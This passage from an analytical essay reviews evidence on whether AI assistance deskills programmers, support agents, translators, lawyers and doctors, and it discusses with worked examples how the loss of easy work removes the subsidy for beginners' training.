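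Evidence covering years instead of hours has to come from studies without random assignment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. It examined their practice records for signs that AI was doing the practice for them. Stronger signs were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to two elite contests that test people without AI. The paper suggests that such contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. If so, employers could also use a test without AI to tell the two groups apart, since their AI-assisted work may look the same.

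### Support agents who kept their gains

The best evidence against deskilling comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that recommended replies to customers. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

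The assistant sometimes failed unexpectedly, which let the researchers test what agents could do without it. During these outages, agents who had worked with the assistant were still more productive than before they first received it. Agents normally improve with experience, but the assistant was introduced in stages, so some agents were still working without it, which helps to separate the effect of experience from that of AI. The agents' English also improved.

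This evidence comes from months of real work, so it deserves at least as much weight as a one-hour experiment. The results may differ because the jobs do. Support agents see many similar questions and find out from the customer whether an answer worked. A programmer who pastes in a solution and moves on gets neither the repetition nor the feedback. Post-editing is somewhere in between, because translators see many drafts but often no one tells them which of their corrections were right.

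### What translators report

No comparable test seems to exist for translators, and the evidence on them consists of opinion surveys. An agency or university could run such a test by having some translators mainly post-edit for a year while others translate from scratch. Both groups would then translate an unfamiliar text and correct a bad draft without help.

*Love's labour's found?*, by Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026), is the most useful of these on how translators use their skills. It covers 216 freelance translators in the UK who answered a questionnaire in October 2023. The researchers sorted their written comments under seven aspects of job quality defined by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions:

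| Aspect of the job | Comments | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospects | 451 | 70% | 10% |
| Earnings | 419 | 80% | 7% |
| Working time | 272 | 26% | 74% |
| Use of skills and freedom to decide | 174 | 49% | 45% |
| Social environment | 91 | 69% | 25% |
| Work intensity | 65 | 89% | 5% |
| Physical environment | 38 | 82% | 18% |

Translators were almost evenly divided on how their skills were used. Those who were satisfied often mentioned the variety and creativity of the work. Many of the others said technology kept them from using their abilities fully. All 18 comments about the future use of their skills were negative, mostly because the translators feared having to do more post-editing.

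These answers describe skills that translators can't use, rather than skills they have lost. They only partly support Braverman's claim about redesigned jobs. Some 40% of respondents felt they had little or no control over their working conditions, and one complained of having to "clean up messes after a machine has done its job". But most of those who commented on working time still liked setting their own hours. And when software approves the easy sentences, translators are left with the hard ones, whereas Braverman expected workers to be left with the simple tasks.

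Although 93% of the translators had a degree, the group's median profit, adjusted to full-time hours, was £28,125 a year, slightly below the £29,500 median salary of UK workers without one. Nearly half were unlikely to recommend the career to others. Yet 69% found the work fulfilling, which may help explain why people stay in it despite the low pay.

Penet and colleagues applied the seven categories after collecting the survey answers, so the number of comments partly reflects which questions they asked. People may also write more when they are unhappy. When asked directly, 53% said they were satisfied with their working conditions. The respondents belonged to professional associations and were 50 years old on average, so the survey provides little evidence about beginners. It also predates today's language models.

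### Junior lawyers and first drafts

There is even less evidence on junior lawyers. In the experiments with law students, researchers timed and graded work done with AI but did not test whether the students could later do it without AI. Job cuts at a firm such as Clifford Chance may mean fewer places for beginners, but they don't show that the remaining beginners are learning less.

The concern is still plausible. A junior lawyer who drafts a clause has to decide which risks it should cover, and learns from the partner's corrections which of those decisions were wrong. When a machine writes the draft, those decisions are already made, and if the draft is good, the junior who checks it may see few corrections to learn from. But sorting irrelevant documents for weeks probably teaches little after the first few days, and losing that work could leave more time for instruction. Which effect is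 larger depends on how the firm uses the freed hours, and no study seems to have measured it.

### Who used to pay for practice

When clients paid the full rate for easy work, they also paid for beginners to practise, though invoices didn't list training. Beginners could do the easy parts almost as quickly as experts, and the income from those parts made up for their slow progress on the hard ones.

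Take a 10,000-word text at €0.10 a word, with 6,000 easy words and 4,000 hard ones. Both people in this invented example translate without a machine:

| | Experienced translator | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the easy words | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Time for the hard words | 10 hours | 25 hours |
| Hourly earnings, whole text | €50 | €27 |
| Hourly earnings, hard words only | €40 | €16 |

If software takes over the easy words and the rate stays the same, the experienced translator's hourly earnings fall by 20% and the beginner's by 41%. Raising the rate to 12.5 cents would restore the experienced translator's €50 an hour, but the beginner would still earn only €20. To earn €27 again, the beginner would have to charge about 17 cents, far more than the experienced translator would charge for better work.

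Discounts on translation memory matches had already begun to remove this subsidy by cutting the pay for familiar sentences. A flat post-editing discount can also remove it if beginners take longer than experts to judge whether a draft is right.

In a law firm, the subsidy came through associates' hours. The ten-hour review in the section on legal work included eight hours by associates, which AI reduced to two. If the firm still wanted its associates to get the other six hours of practice, it would have to pay for them itself. At a cost of $300 an hour, that is $1,800 a review, nearly all of the $2,000 margin the firm used to earn. Clients are unlikely to pay for this practice. Law firms already fail to collect about 14% of the value of associates' recorded time, and some of that may be time clients regarded as training.

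An employer can recover the cost of training only if the trainee stays. A firm that trains its associates well may lose them to a competitor that spent nothing on training and can offer higher salaries. Translation agencies have even less reason to pay for training, because their freelancers can work for a rival the same week. A freelance beginner has to pay for practice alone, through low earnings or another job.

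This argument shows how the old prices could support training, but nobody seems to have measured how much training they paid for. It also assumes that easy work teaches something useful. The Codeforces results give some support to this assumption, since users who seemed to let AI do their practice improved more slowly. But those results may not apply to freelancers, who take whatever work the agency sends, because competitive programmers choose problems to learn from.

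### Learning from a good draft

One reply is that a beginner can learn more from a good machine draft than from struggling alone. The draft can show the usual term for an engine part or the standard wording of a warranty clause, and the beginner sees many more examples in a day. The support agents seem to have learned this way.

The other studies are less encouraging. In Turkey, the safeguards mostly prevented harm rather than improving learning. The seven programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored 65%, about the same as those who had no AI. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the software pointed them out, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected this gain to last. After the AI was removed, the doctors' detection rate was somewhat higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for changes in their patients and other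 factors.

Students who read mainly machine output could also pick up bad habits, such as treating the flatter style that Toral found in post-edited texts as normal, though this too is untested.

How beginners are paid can determine whether they use a machine draft to learn. Comparing the draft with their own attempt takes longer than accepting it, and a per-word rate doesn't cover the extra time. An agency could pay beginners by the hour and have an experienced translator explain the corrections, but it would have to fund this as a training cost.

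### Skills that may no longer matter

Another reply is that some lost skills are not worth keeping. Few clients care whether a programmer can remember a library's exact commands. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer can easily look up syntax. A fall in unaided performance matters only if the person will have to work unaided, or needs the same skill to supervise the machine.

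By that test, much of what the studies measured still matters. The programmers' largest deficit was in finding errors. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell in examinations without AI. A translator who can no longer interpret a sentence independently is less likely to notice that the machine has left out "not".

The reply becomes stronger as machines improve. In the contract check example, the expert's reading cost more than it was worth once serious errors were rare enough, and few clients would then pay to preserve the skill behind it. But a profession takes years to train people, while a machine's error rate can change in months and varies by type of text. A trade that stops training people too early can't quickly produce experts if some of its work turns out to need them.

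Keeping some unaided work need not cost much. Suppose an agency pays €70 for each 1,000-word post-editing job, and a translator needs one hour with the machine's draft or two without it. If the agency paid its full €100 rate for one job in ten and had the translator do that job without the draft, ten jobs would cost €730 instead of €700, or about 4% more. The translator's average earnings would fall from €70 to about €66 an hour, because the ten jobs would take 11 hours. Whether one job in ten is enough to maintain the skill is unknown.
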